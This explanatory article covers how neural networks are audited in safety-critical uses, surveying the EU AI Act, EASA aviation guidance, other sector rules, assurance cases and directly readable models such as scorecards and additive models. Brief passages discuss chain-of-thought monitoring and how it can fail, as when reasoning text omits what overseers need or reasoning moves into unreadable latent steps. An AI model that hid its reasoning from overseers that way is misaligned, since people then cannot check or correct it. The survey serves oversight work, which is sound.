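# Transparency Requirements and Network Design Constraints for Safety-Critical AI That Must Be Audited

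## What it means to audit a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through many small calculations, using settings it learns from examples. Hospitals use neural networks to read scans, aviation companies are developing them to assist pilots and air traffic controllers, and software agents built on them carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some are part of safety-critical systems, which are systems whose failure can kill, injure or cause comparable harm. In an audit, someone other than the builders examines whether a system meets stated requirements. Auditors have long examined aircraft, medicines and company accounts, but neural networks are harder to audit because their builders did not write the rules that the networks follow.

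### How a network computes

The basic unit of a network, a neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the activation function. A common choice for f, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. For example, if a neuron has weights 1.2 and −0.4 and a constant of 0.1, inputs of 1 and 2 give 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. Inputs of 0.5 and 2 give −0.1, so it outputs zero. This output is called the neuron's activation, and it varies with the inputs while the weights stay fixed.

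A neural network's neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer processes the raw data, such as pixels or sensor readings, and each later layer processes the activations of the layer before it. The network's architecture is the fixed arrangement of its layers, connections and information paths. In an image network, early layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

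A training program sets a neural network's weights, which are not entered by hand and usually start as random values. The program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss, L), calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Large models go through billions or trillions of examples.

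In conventional flight software, an auditor can find the line of code that sets off a warning below a certain altitude and trace it back to a written requirement. A trained network has no such line, because any rule it follows exists only as the joint effect of many weights, and a single weight usually plays a part in many behaviours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* quotes this remark but applies it only to the inner workings of the connected neurons. Engineers know every arithmetic step the network performs, but they mostly cannot explain what those steps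 do together.

Most language models, the networks behind chatbots, are transformers. The program cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from the lists of earlier tokens, in proportions that depend on the text. In "the pilot slowed down because she was landing", the list for "she" can take in a lot of information from the list for "pilot". After the last layer, the model computes a score zᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs through the layers again for the next, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds.

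Because a model has a fixed number of layers, it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down. Its opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation it can perform without passing through a readable step. Developers therefore train models to write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replied at once answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model wrote out three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans and a candle), compared them with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. A different architecture could do such extra steps without text by feeding its internal numbers back through its layers. This is called latent reasoning, and it would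 leave an auditor no written reasoning to read.

### What an auditor can examine

Test results are the easiest evidence to get because they need only black-box access, which covers a model's inputs and outputs. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports that a large language model with a calculator and permission to query clinical prediction networks carried out a routine audit from start to finish, so the vendor would not have had to hand over any weights. The language model did no better than a few lines of code once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. It also reported the networks' noise and training artefacts as faithfully as the structure the researchers had planted, so somebody still had to decide which findings mattered.

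The number of tests also limits what an auditor can conclude. If a network passes n independent tests without a failure, on cases drawn from the conditions it will meet in use, an auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. At that confidence, 3,000 tests without a failure support only a claim of less than one failure in a thousand. Conditions in the open world also change, which weakens even that claim. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) accepts that engineers must judge complex learning systems mainly by experiment, but adds that some properties can be assessed only with access to an agent's internal knowledge and reasoning, which current systems generally do not provide in a form that can be inspected.

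Design documents explain what the system is for, where its training data came from and how the team checked it, none of which the tests cover. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes a narrow kind of audit, which probes outputs for different inputs, from a broad kind that also examines data management, technical documentation and archived logs. The broad kind can extend much further, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of things that an auditor of a leading AI company might ask for, including board minutes, records of computing use and casual conversations with staff.

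A log is any record produced by using the system. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a language-model agent's log can include the user's messages, the model's replies and chain of thought, its calls to outside tools and their results, and details such as times and error codes.

Auditors with white-box access can also study the network's weights and activations. Brundage and colleagues also describe grey-box access, which may include chains of thought or the raw scores for each token but not the full weights. Even full access does not guarantee understanding. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft standard on transparency, leaves open whether something is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand how the whole behaves. One common response is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate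 method produces after the network gives its output, such as a map of the pixels that most influenced a diagnosis. Its value depends on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the network computed.

The chain of thought raises the same worry, although it looks like plain English. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) names three ways reading it can fail. The text may omit information an overseer needs, it may present that information in a form that people or other models cannot easily follow, or it may be clear and the overseer may still draw the wrong conclusion. The first failure is the worst for an audit because even a better reader cannot make up for the missing information.

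### Who needs transparency, and when

IEEE Standard 7001-2021, which Winfield and colleagues helped to draft, treats transparency as owed to particular people and sets separate levels for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers. For safety-critical systems, three audiences matter most.

A certifier assesses a system before anyone relies on it, and needs reason to believe it will behave properly in all the conditions it may meet. At the lowest level of the IEEE draft, the certifier needs a technical specification and evidence of how the designer tested the system. Higher levels may add source code, the composition and origin of the training data, and anything else needed to repeat the tests. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* distinguishes global explanations, which describe the logic of a whole model, from local ones, which explain a single decision. Certifiers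 tend to favour global explanations.

The operator, such as a pilot or a doctor, is dealing with a single case and often has very little time. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning therefore treats "operational explainability" as a separate matter. An assistant that suggests a diversion airport should give the crew the information they need to judge the suggestion, and in an emergency it should keep the explanation short enough for them to take in.

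Investigators arrive after the harm and need records to reconstruct what happened. The IEEE draft sets out increasingly demanding levels of recording for robots. The first is a device that records the surroundings, the second a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements, the third a log of high-level decisions, and the fourth a record of the reasons for those decisions. The fourth level is hard to meet with a neural network. A trained network doesn't store reasons that can be copied the way sensor readings can, so someone has to design the system to produce them or infer them later. EASA anticipates a more modest record of the sequence of inputs and outputs and the exchanges between the system and its user, kept in crashworthy memory if the system flies.

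Investigators may need to look well beyond the network. The insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate patients' recovery times and recommend coverage. Managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predictions, and patients lost coverage for care that their own doctors thought necessary. Investigators could not have found that target in the model's weights. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* recounts that in March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to produce internal documents, including policies, training materials and employee performance records.

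EASA expects the operator's need for explanation to grow as a system takes over more of the work, then disappear in fully autonomous operation, where no operator remains. It expects certifiers and investigators to need insight at every level of automation.

### What a rule can bind

A regulator who wants an auditable system can write three kinds of rules. Performance rules set a standard for the system's results. For example, a rule might require a network that reads chest scans to miss no more than two tumours in a hundred in a stated group of patients. Documentation rules require documents and logs, such as an account of the training data and a stored copy of every scan with its output. Design rules constrain how the network is built, for example by requiring it to reach its conclusions through findings that a radiologist can name.

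Rules on results let builders choose the design, but they depend heavily on the quality of the tests. An auditor can often check a design rule by reading the plans, before anyone has spent money on training, but compliance does little good if the required design does not make the system safer or easier to check. Many existing texts do not prescribe a network architecture. Winfield and colleagues stress that the IEEE draft specifies the kind of transparency a system must offer but not how to build it. EASA's concept paper asks applicants to provide a means of recording operational data, which is a rule on the record, and to design the system to indicate how confident it is in its outputs. The second is a design rule, but builders could satisfy it with many different architectures.

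A design constraint, in the sense that matters here, limits which architectures, training methods or ways of running a network are allowed. The main ones are these:

| Constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Readable functional form | A risk score is a sum of separate terms, one each for age, blood pressure and so on |
| Limited size | A collision-avoidance network has at most a few hundred neurons |
| Permitted activation functions | Every neuron uses the ReLU |
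| Named intermediate concepts | A knee X-ray network first scores bone spurs and joint narrowing, then grades the disease from those scores alone |
| Frozen weights | The network in the aircraft is exactly the one that the authority approved, and does not learn in flight |
| Repeatable computation | The same input on the same hardware always gives the same output |
| No hidden recurrence | A language model may do extra steps of reasoning only by writing text |
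| Built-in logging | An agent stores each tool call with its time, its parameters and its result |

Limiting a network's size and its choice of activation functions makes proofs about it easier. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, so fifty of them allow up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about a thousand trillion, and a proof may have to cover a large share of them. Repeatable computation helps an investigator replay the moments before a crash. Repeatability is not automatic, because language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, and parallel chips can add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding.

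Regulators and researchers already support some of these constraints. EASA's proposed framework would initially exclude systems that keep learning in use, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers build in logs that record actions, rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The constraint on recurrence has support from *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), which holds that such safety cases will work only if the most advanced systems keep a chain of thought that people can monitor.

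### Five views on how far rules should reach

Some researchers want builders to use inherently interpretable models, which a person can read directly, wherever these perform well enough, and *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi et al., 2025) gives practitioners this advice. Supporters of formal verification want networks that allow a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. They also want a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the network in use and can hand over to a safe fallback. For language models, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the readable chain of thought as a new and fragile opportunity for safety, and people who share this view want developers to keep it readable. Others would leave design unrestricted and focus on mechanistic interpretability, which Warwick Business School's *How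 can you trust AI?* describes as an attempt to open the box and map what a network computes. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam et al., 2026) proposes approving a system for a specific use based on independent checks, monitoring, a named responsible party and a way to withdraw approval, with knowledge of the mechanism as one kind of evidence among several.

Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and cannot explain itself, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time and can explain every decision. They think most people would hesitate to trust the tool. Konrad and colleagues would want to know whether the 2% holds for the patients in question, and who can withdraw the tool if it stops holding. An advocate of readable models would dispute the set-up and ask how much accuracy, if any, a readable tool would lose. The doctor's explanations are useful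 only if they are true and help a colleague notice the 15% of cases in which the doctor is wrong. The same two tests apply to any explanation that comes with a machine's output.

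## What current rules require of the network

Most current rules for neural networks in safety-critical systems apply to the system's results and records. Rules that cover design usually set a goal, such as output that a user can interpret, and let the builder choose a network that meets it. The European Union's general law on AI includes such goals, and the EU's aviation regulator has begun to work out what they mean for engineers.

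### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act (running a water supply, for example) or because it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under the product laws in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A feature that only adds convenience therefore counts only if its failure would be dangerous.

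Articles 11 to 15 matter most for an audit. Article 11 requires the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to prepare technical documentation. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists the minimum contents. The provider must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, and how much its different parameters matter. The documentation must also state the computing resources used in development and the origin of the training data, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

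Annex IV requires the provider to document any trade-off it made when choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. A hospital supplier may give up some interpretability for accuracy by choosing a deep network over a readable model, but an auditor should be able to find that decision in the file. The file must also describe the "system architecture", which in Annex IV means how software components feed into one another. A supplier could satisfy that item by presenting a whole neural network as one component, although the items on logic and design choices would require more detail.

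In the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after sale and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. The article does not require a record of the network's activations or of the reasons for a decision. The provider of a network that reads scans could probably comply by storing each scan with its score, the time, the software version and any errors. An investigator could use that record to replay a case but would still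 have to work out why the network gave that score.

*Article 13*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes closest to a rule on the network itself. Providers must design and develop a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it properly. Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. On a demanding reading, a doctor cannot interpret a score without some idea of what produced it, so the provider of a deep network must add explanations or choose another kind of model. On a less demanding reading, the doctor only needs to know what the score means and when to distrust it. For example, if 80 of every 100 past scans with a score of 0.8 turned out to show a tumour, a doctor who knows this can interpret the score without knowing how the network computed it.

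Article 13 requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, so it does not settle which reading is right. The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help a provider comply. Post-hoc explanations therefore seem acceptable, and the article contains no test of their faithfulness.

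Article 14 requires human oversight. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the people who oversee a system should be able to understand its capacities and limits and interpret its output correctly. They should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* adds that they must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system in a safe state. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's introduction, refers to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", where appropriate, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty on its own. The maker of an insulin pump could satisfy Recital 73 with a fixed dose limit outside the network,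 whatever the network's architecture.

Article 15 mainly regulates results, requiring a system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. It does not prescribe a single method of showing this, so a provider could rely on tests or, for a small enough network, on mathematical proof. It also allows systems that keep learning after sale, as long as the provider reduces the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later operation. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, come under separate duties, with a code of practice and inspections by the EU's AI Office.

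### When the duties apply, and to which products

None of these five articles applies yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amendment moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Lawmakers delayed them mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the law.

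The standards would give words like "sufficiently" and "appropriate" an engineering meaning. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Without such a standard, the company must describe in its Annex IV file how it met the requirement by other means. *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft European standard, has clauses on logging, technical documentation and instructions for use. Its logging clauses follow Article 12 closely and deal separately with events that indicate a risk, those that indicate a substantial modification, and those that the provider or deployer needs for monitoring. Under the amendment, the Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to meet the AI Act and product law together with less paperwork.

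A supplier that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. In 2029, a private hospital could still buy a scan reader whose maker has never had to comply with Article 13. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to keep an old network unchanged, even if a newer design would be easier to audit.

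The AI Act applies alongside product law to the products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, though the Commission can limit particular requirements where product law already protects people equally well. Articles 11 to 15 do not apply directly to the products in Section B, which include aircraft and road vehicles. The EU will instead write matching requirements into each sector's own law. The amendment moved machinery into Section B and requires the Commission to ensure that the matching rules for machinery apply by 2 August 2028.

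### Aviation

EASA is drafting the matching requirements for civil aviation. Its most detailed published guidance is a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper is not law, but EASA can apply the paper's objectives to individual certification projects, and applicants can use it to learn early what evidence the agency is likely to expect.

The paper sorts systems into three levels by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system assists by gathering information or recommending an action, but a person decides and acts. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, while a person oversees everything it does, can override it and remains accountable. At Level 3, the system has full authority to decide and act, either with a person monitoring it remotely or with nobody involved. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA also describes a Level 0, for automation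 that collects and analyses information with no link to a decision. The levels do not specify the kind of network, so the same runway-detection network could be at Level 1 if it advised a pilot and at Level 3 if it landed the aircraft alone.

**Learning assurance.** Aviation engineers normally use development assurance to show that software is safe. They break each requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to a piece of code, and they check the work at every stage. A trained network has no such pieces, so for the parts that learn from data EASA instead proposes learning assurance, a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in the learning process and showing that the network performs well enough on unseen data.

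The applicant first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network has to work. For a network that finds runways in camera images, this might include the types of runway, the weather and the angle of approach. The applicant shows that the training and test data represent that range, trains the model and verifies it. The applicant then converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, because the conversion can introduce errors. EASA describes the process as W-shaped.

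The evidence holds only for the conditions and equipment it covered. A company that wants to use an approved network at another airport must collect data on the new conditions and repeat much of the verification. If the company only moves the network to a different computer, the evidence about learning remains valid, but the company must show that the network works correctly on the new computer.

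**Explainability for two audiences.** EASA accepts that learning assurance may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex network, so it adds explainability objectives. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need what the concept paper calls development and post-operations explainability. They want to know how inputs lead to outputs, where the model performs badly, whether any bias remains and whether it does anything unintended. Pilots and controllers need operational explainability, which should help them anticipate what the system will do.

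An applicant must document the methods it will use to meet the engineers' and investigators' needs. EASA's examples for image networks include visualising what individual filters respond to, finding the inputs that most strongly activate a part of the network, and drawing saliency maps of the most influential pixels. All three are applied to a conventional deep network after training. EASA offers them as illustrations and expects research to produce better ones. If no method can explain the network well enough, the applicant may have to address the remaining risk another way.

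Several objectives require the system around the network to be able to check whether its inputs are still within the operational design domain, its outputs are within expected performance limits, and its confidence is high enough. The system must also record the results of these checks. The airline can then monitor how crews use the system, the manufacturer can look for gradual drift away from the conditions assumed in training, and investigators can reconstruct an accident. A separate recorder may store the results, so the recording requirement barely constrains the network's architecture.

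Under one objective, an applicant that needs only some of an off-the-shelf model's functions should analyse the unused ones and prepare to deactivate them. This objective fits neural networks badly. Engineers may be able to disable a module in conventional software, but one weight in a network can serve several functions, so the applicant may find it easier to train a smaller model for the single task.

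EASA's firmest restriction depends on how much harm a failure could do. Each item of aircraft hardware or software has a development assurance level, with A the most critical. For supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, EASA will at first reject any application whose machine-learning component contains items at level A or B, or at the corresponding levels in air traffic management. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D and its equivalents. Engineers can sometimes lower an item's level because of safeguards elsewhere in the design, but EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine-learning component.

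EASA imposes this restriction because it has little operating experience with such systems and because there is no accepted way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It intends to revisit this. For now, a small additive model learned from data would face the same restriction as a deep network, even though an inspector could check it by hand. EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards are already pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which works from facts and rules written by people.

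In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on the tool's output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

EASA began to turn its guidance into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA's summary describes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, divides the work into a general framework, accepted ways of complying with it, and changes to the existing rules of each branch of aviation. It lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from pilot licensing to drones.

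The changes to existing rules are to come in a second proposal. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue it in 2026, and Halldale quotes the agency as saying that the proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. It had apparently not appeared by September 2026, when EASA's list of recent work for the conference included only the first proposal. EASA released a further draft of the concept paper, Issue 03, in June, which it says extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August.

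Industry is also developing a standard to go with these rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, which set technical standards for aerospace, formed a joint group to write ARP6983/ED-324, which is meant to describe a process for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning. The group was still working on it when EASA wrote its 2024 paper, and EASA planned to use the standard to help complete its own list of accepted methods. The standard would give applicants a more settled account of what evidence to produce, but it would help them with certification only once EASA accepted it.

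### Medical devices, vehicles, nuclear plants and banks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe a model's architecture, inputs, training data and testing when they apply to sell a device. The FDA finalised separate guidance on planned changes in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a plan that lists its intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The weights of a network in a hospital can therefore differ from those the FDA first reviewed, as long as any retraining stays within the plan.

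In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for carmakers. It describes how to argue that an AI component in a vehicle is safe, and covers the data, the training and the monitoring of cars on the road. Binding rules come from the United Nations' forum on vehicle regulations. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. It specifies how the car must behave and requires it to record events such as the moment the system took over or asked the driver to take back control. The forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, based on safety cases, audits of manufacturers and monitoring in use.

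The nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers principles but creates no new requirements. Its advice on architecture is mostly about the whole system, where designers can limit the harm if an AI component fails.

In September 2025, Canada's financial regulator finalised Guideline E-23 on the risks of using models. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. A bank's credit model rarely endangers lives, but the regulator still has to oversee models that are hard to explain. Banks and insurers must keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, and review and monitor it according to that rating. They must also consider how far they can explain a model's output, and the regulator expects more for riskier uses.

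### Arguing that a system is interpretable enough

The builder must show that a particular system meets a goal such as sufficient transparency. Safety engineers already use assurance cases for this purpose. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) sets out a reusable argument of this kind.

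The argument starts from the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The builder fills in which model it is, what kind of interpretability it offers, and who needs it, when and where. Three further claims then support the main one:

- **The method is right.** It provides the kind of interpretability that the main claim promises, and it is faithful enough to what the model does.
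- **The context is right.** The explanation reaches the people who need it, in the place where they work and at a useful time. A doctor may need one with every diagnosis, whereas an autonomous vehicle may need to produce one only after an incident.
- **The format is right.** The audience can understand it.

The builder has to supply evidence for each claim. Ward and Habli want the argument to develop alongside the system, from the first data collection to its use in practice. They distinguish evidence that an explanation satisfies its users from evidence that it is accurate, because an explanation can convince people and still describe the model incorrectly.

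Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that detects retinal disease. One network turns an eye scan into a map of its tissues. A second network uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a recommended referral, each with a level of confidence. Clinicians also identify the tissues before diagnosing, so they can follow the system's steps and look at the map beside each result. Neither network is readable on its own, but Ward and Habli still count the system's logic as transparent, and as faithful by definition, since the second network works from the map that the clinicians see.

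This holds for the connection between the networks but not for the calculations inside them. A clinician can compare the map with the scan and notice that the first network has mislabelled a patch of fluid. If the map is correct and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician can still work from the map, but it does not show where the second network went wrong. The pattern also has no threshold for "sufficiently", so an assessor still has to judge whether the design is transparent enough.

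The map is a design constraint that names intermediate concepts, and no regulator had to prescribe it. Ward and Habli assume the system would have been equally accurate without the map, but they do not test this. If a regulator accepts the two-network design because of the map and rejects an otherwise similar system without one, other builders will have a reason to copy the design even though the written rule states only a goal.

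The table compares the sectors. "Architecture" in the last column refers to the network alone, without the system around it.

| Sector | Main demand | Does it constrain architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems (AI Act) | Documentation, automatic logs, output that deployers can interpret, human oversight, accuracy and robustness; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Indirectly: Article 13 sets a design goal that different networks could meet |
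| Aviation (EASA's 2024 guidance) | Learning assurance, explainability for two audiences, monitoring and recording | Indirectly: any learned component is excluded at first from the most critical functions |
| Medical devices (FDA guidance) | A description of the model, evidence of performance, and a plan for later changes | No, but the manufacturer should disclose the architecture |
| Road vehicles (ISO/PAS 8800, UN Regulation 157) | A safety argument under the ISO document; required behaviour and stored events under the UN rule | No |
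| Nuclear (joint regulators' paper) | Principles for managing the risk of AI failure | No: the advice is mostly about the surrounding system |
| Finance (Canada's E-23) | Inventory, risk rating, review and monitoring of models | No, but a hard-to-explain model may need stronger controls |

None of the texts in the table forbids a network architecture outright. EASA's exclusion comes closest, but it depends on whether a component learned from data and how critical its function is, so a builder could not avoid it by choosing different layers or connections.

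## The case for models that people can read directly

Current rules mostly let a supplier sell a network that nobody can read, as long as enough information or explanation comes with its output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that decisions that can harm people's health or take away their freedom should use inherently interpretable models rather than black boxes with post-hoc explanations.

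Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, the simpler model could replace the black box. An imperfect imitation is wrong about some cases, and its users can't tell which. It may also make the same predictions as the black box using different variables. Suppose a black box predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an explanation based on race could match most of the predictions even though the black box never used race.

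This argument is weaker against explanations that describe a single decision and do not try to imitate the model. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin replies that the smallest change may differ from one person to the next, and that knowing it does not help an official weigh facts missing from the database. Judges who use COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting re-arrest, face this problem because its score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which Rudin thinks many judges may not know. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person, and if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

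Rudin proposes two rules for regulators. The stricter one would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require a company that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so the company would have to try them. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act already asks providers to document trade-offs, and the milder rule would add an accuracy figure to that documentation. Rudin accepts that the ban would not solve every problem, and that companies might abandon some useful applications if regulators applied it too broadly. Regulators would also need to define "interpretable", and Rudin thinks the definition has to differ from one field to another.

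### Rules and scorecards

The simplest readable models are short lists of rules. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
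4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A computer program produced this list from records in Broward County, Florida, where the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. An auditor can see at once that the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, and can ask whether the law allows this. A standard network would spread the influence of sex over thousands of weights. A decision tree is also easy to follow, because each case takes one path through a series of yes-or-no questions.

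The program looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so removes at least one percentage point of error. The search is difficult because there are so many possible lists. Older methods took a shortcut, adding one condition at a time, and could end up with 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. The newer program found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

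Scorecards add up whole-number points to estimate a risk, and doctors already use hundreds of them. Rudin shows a machine-learned scorecard that predicts re-arrest within three years of release. It has five lines: three add points for prior arrests, one adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and one subtracts a point for release at 40 or over. A person with no prior arrests scores 1 if released at 22, 0 at 30 and −1 at 45, which correspond to risks of 50%, 26.9% and 11.9%. A defence lawyer could check the sum by hand and see which facts the card leaves out.

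### Additive models and the pneumonia case

A scorecard is crude because risk rarely jumps by a whole point on a birthday. A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each x is one input, such as age, and each f is a curve that a person can read on a graph. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model converts the score to a probability using p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, and people can read these terms as heat maps.

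*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of this kind that predicts death from pneumonia. A constant of −2.197 gives a risk of 10%, close to the average for the patients in the paper. The table uses the paper's figures for age and high fever, with the effect of fever rounded to one point and the other terms assumed to cancel out.

| | Patient aged 86 | Patient aged 40 |
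|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Age | +0.35 | −0.27 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Total score | −0.847 | −1.467 |
| Risk of death | 30% | 19% |

An auditor can see how much each fact contributed to a patient's result, and can read the whole age curve to see how the model treats every age, including ages that are rare in the test data.

Caruana and colleagues wanted readable models in part because of a research project in the mid-1990s. The project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical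 Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers showed the rule to doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

The rule was true of the records, but a hospital that followed it would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive. Ordinary testing would not have exposed this danger, because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, so the rule predicted their survival correctly.

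The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women might also have received unusually vigorous treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler additive method in which every curve is a straight line, although it was less accurate.

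Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. Their model had 56 graphs, and the one for asthma again showed lower risk. They could fix this by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing its graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, perhaps for the same reason, and the original project had missed both patterns. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because the records contained no values between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

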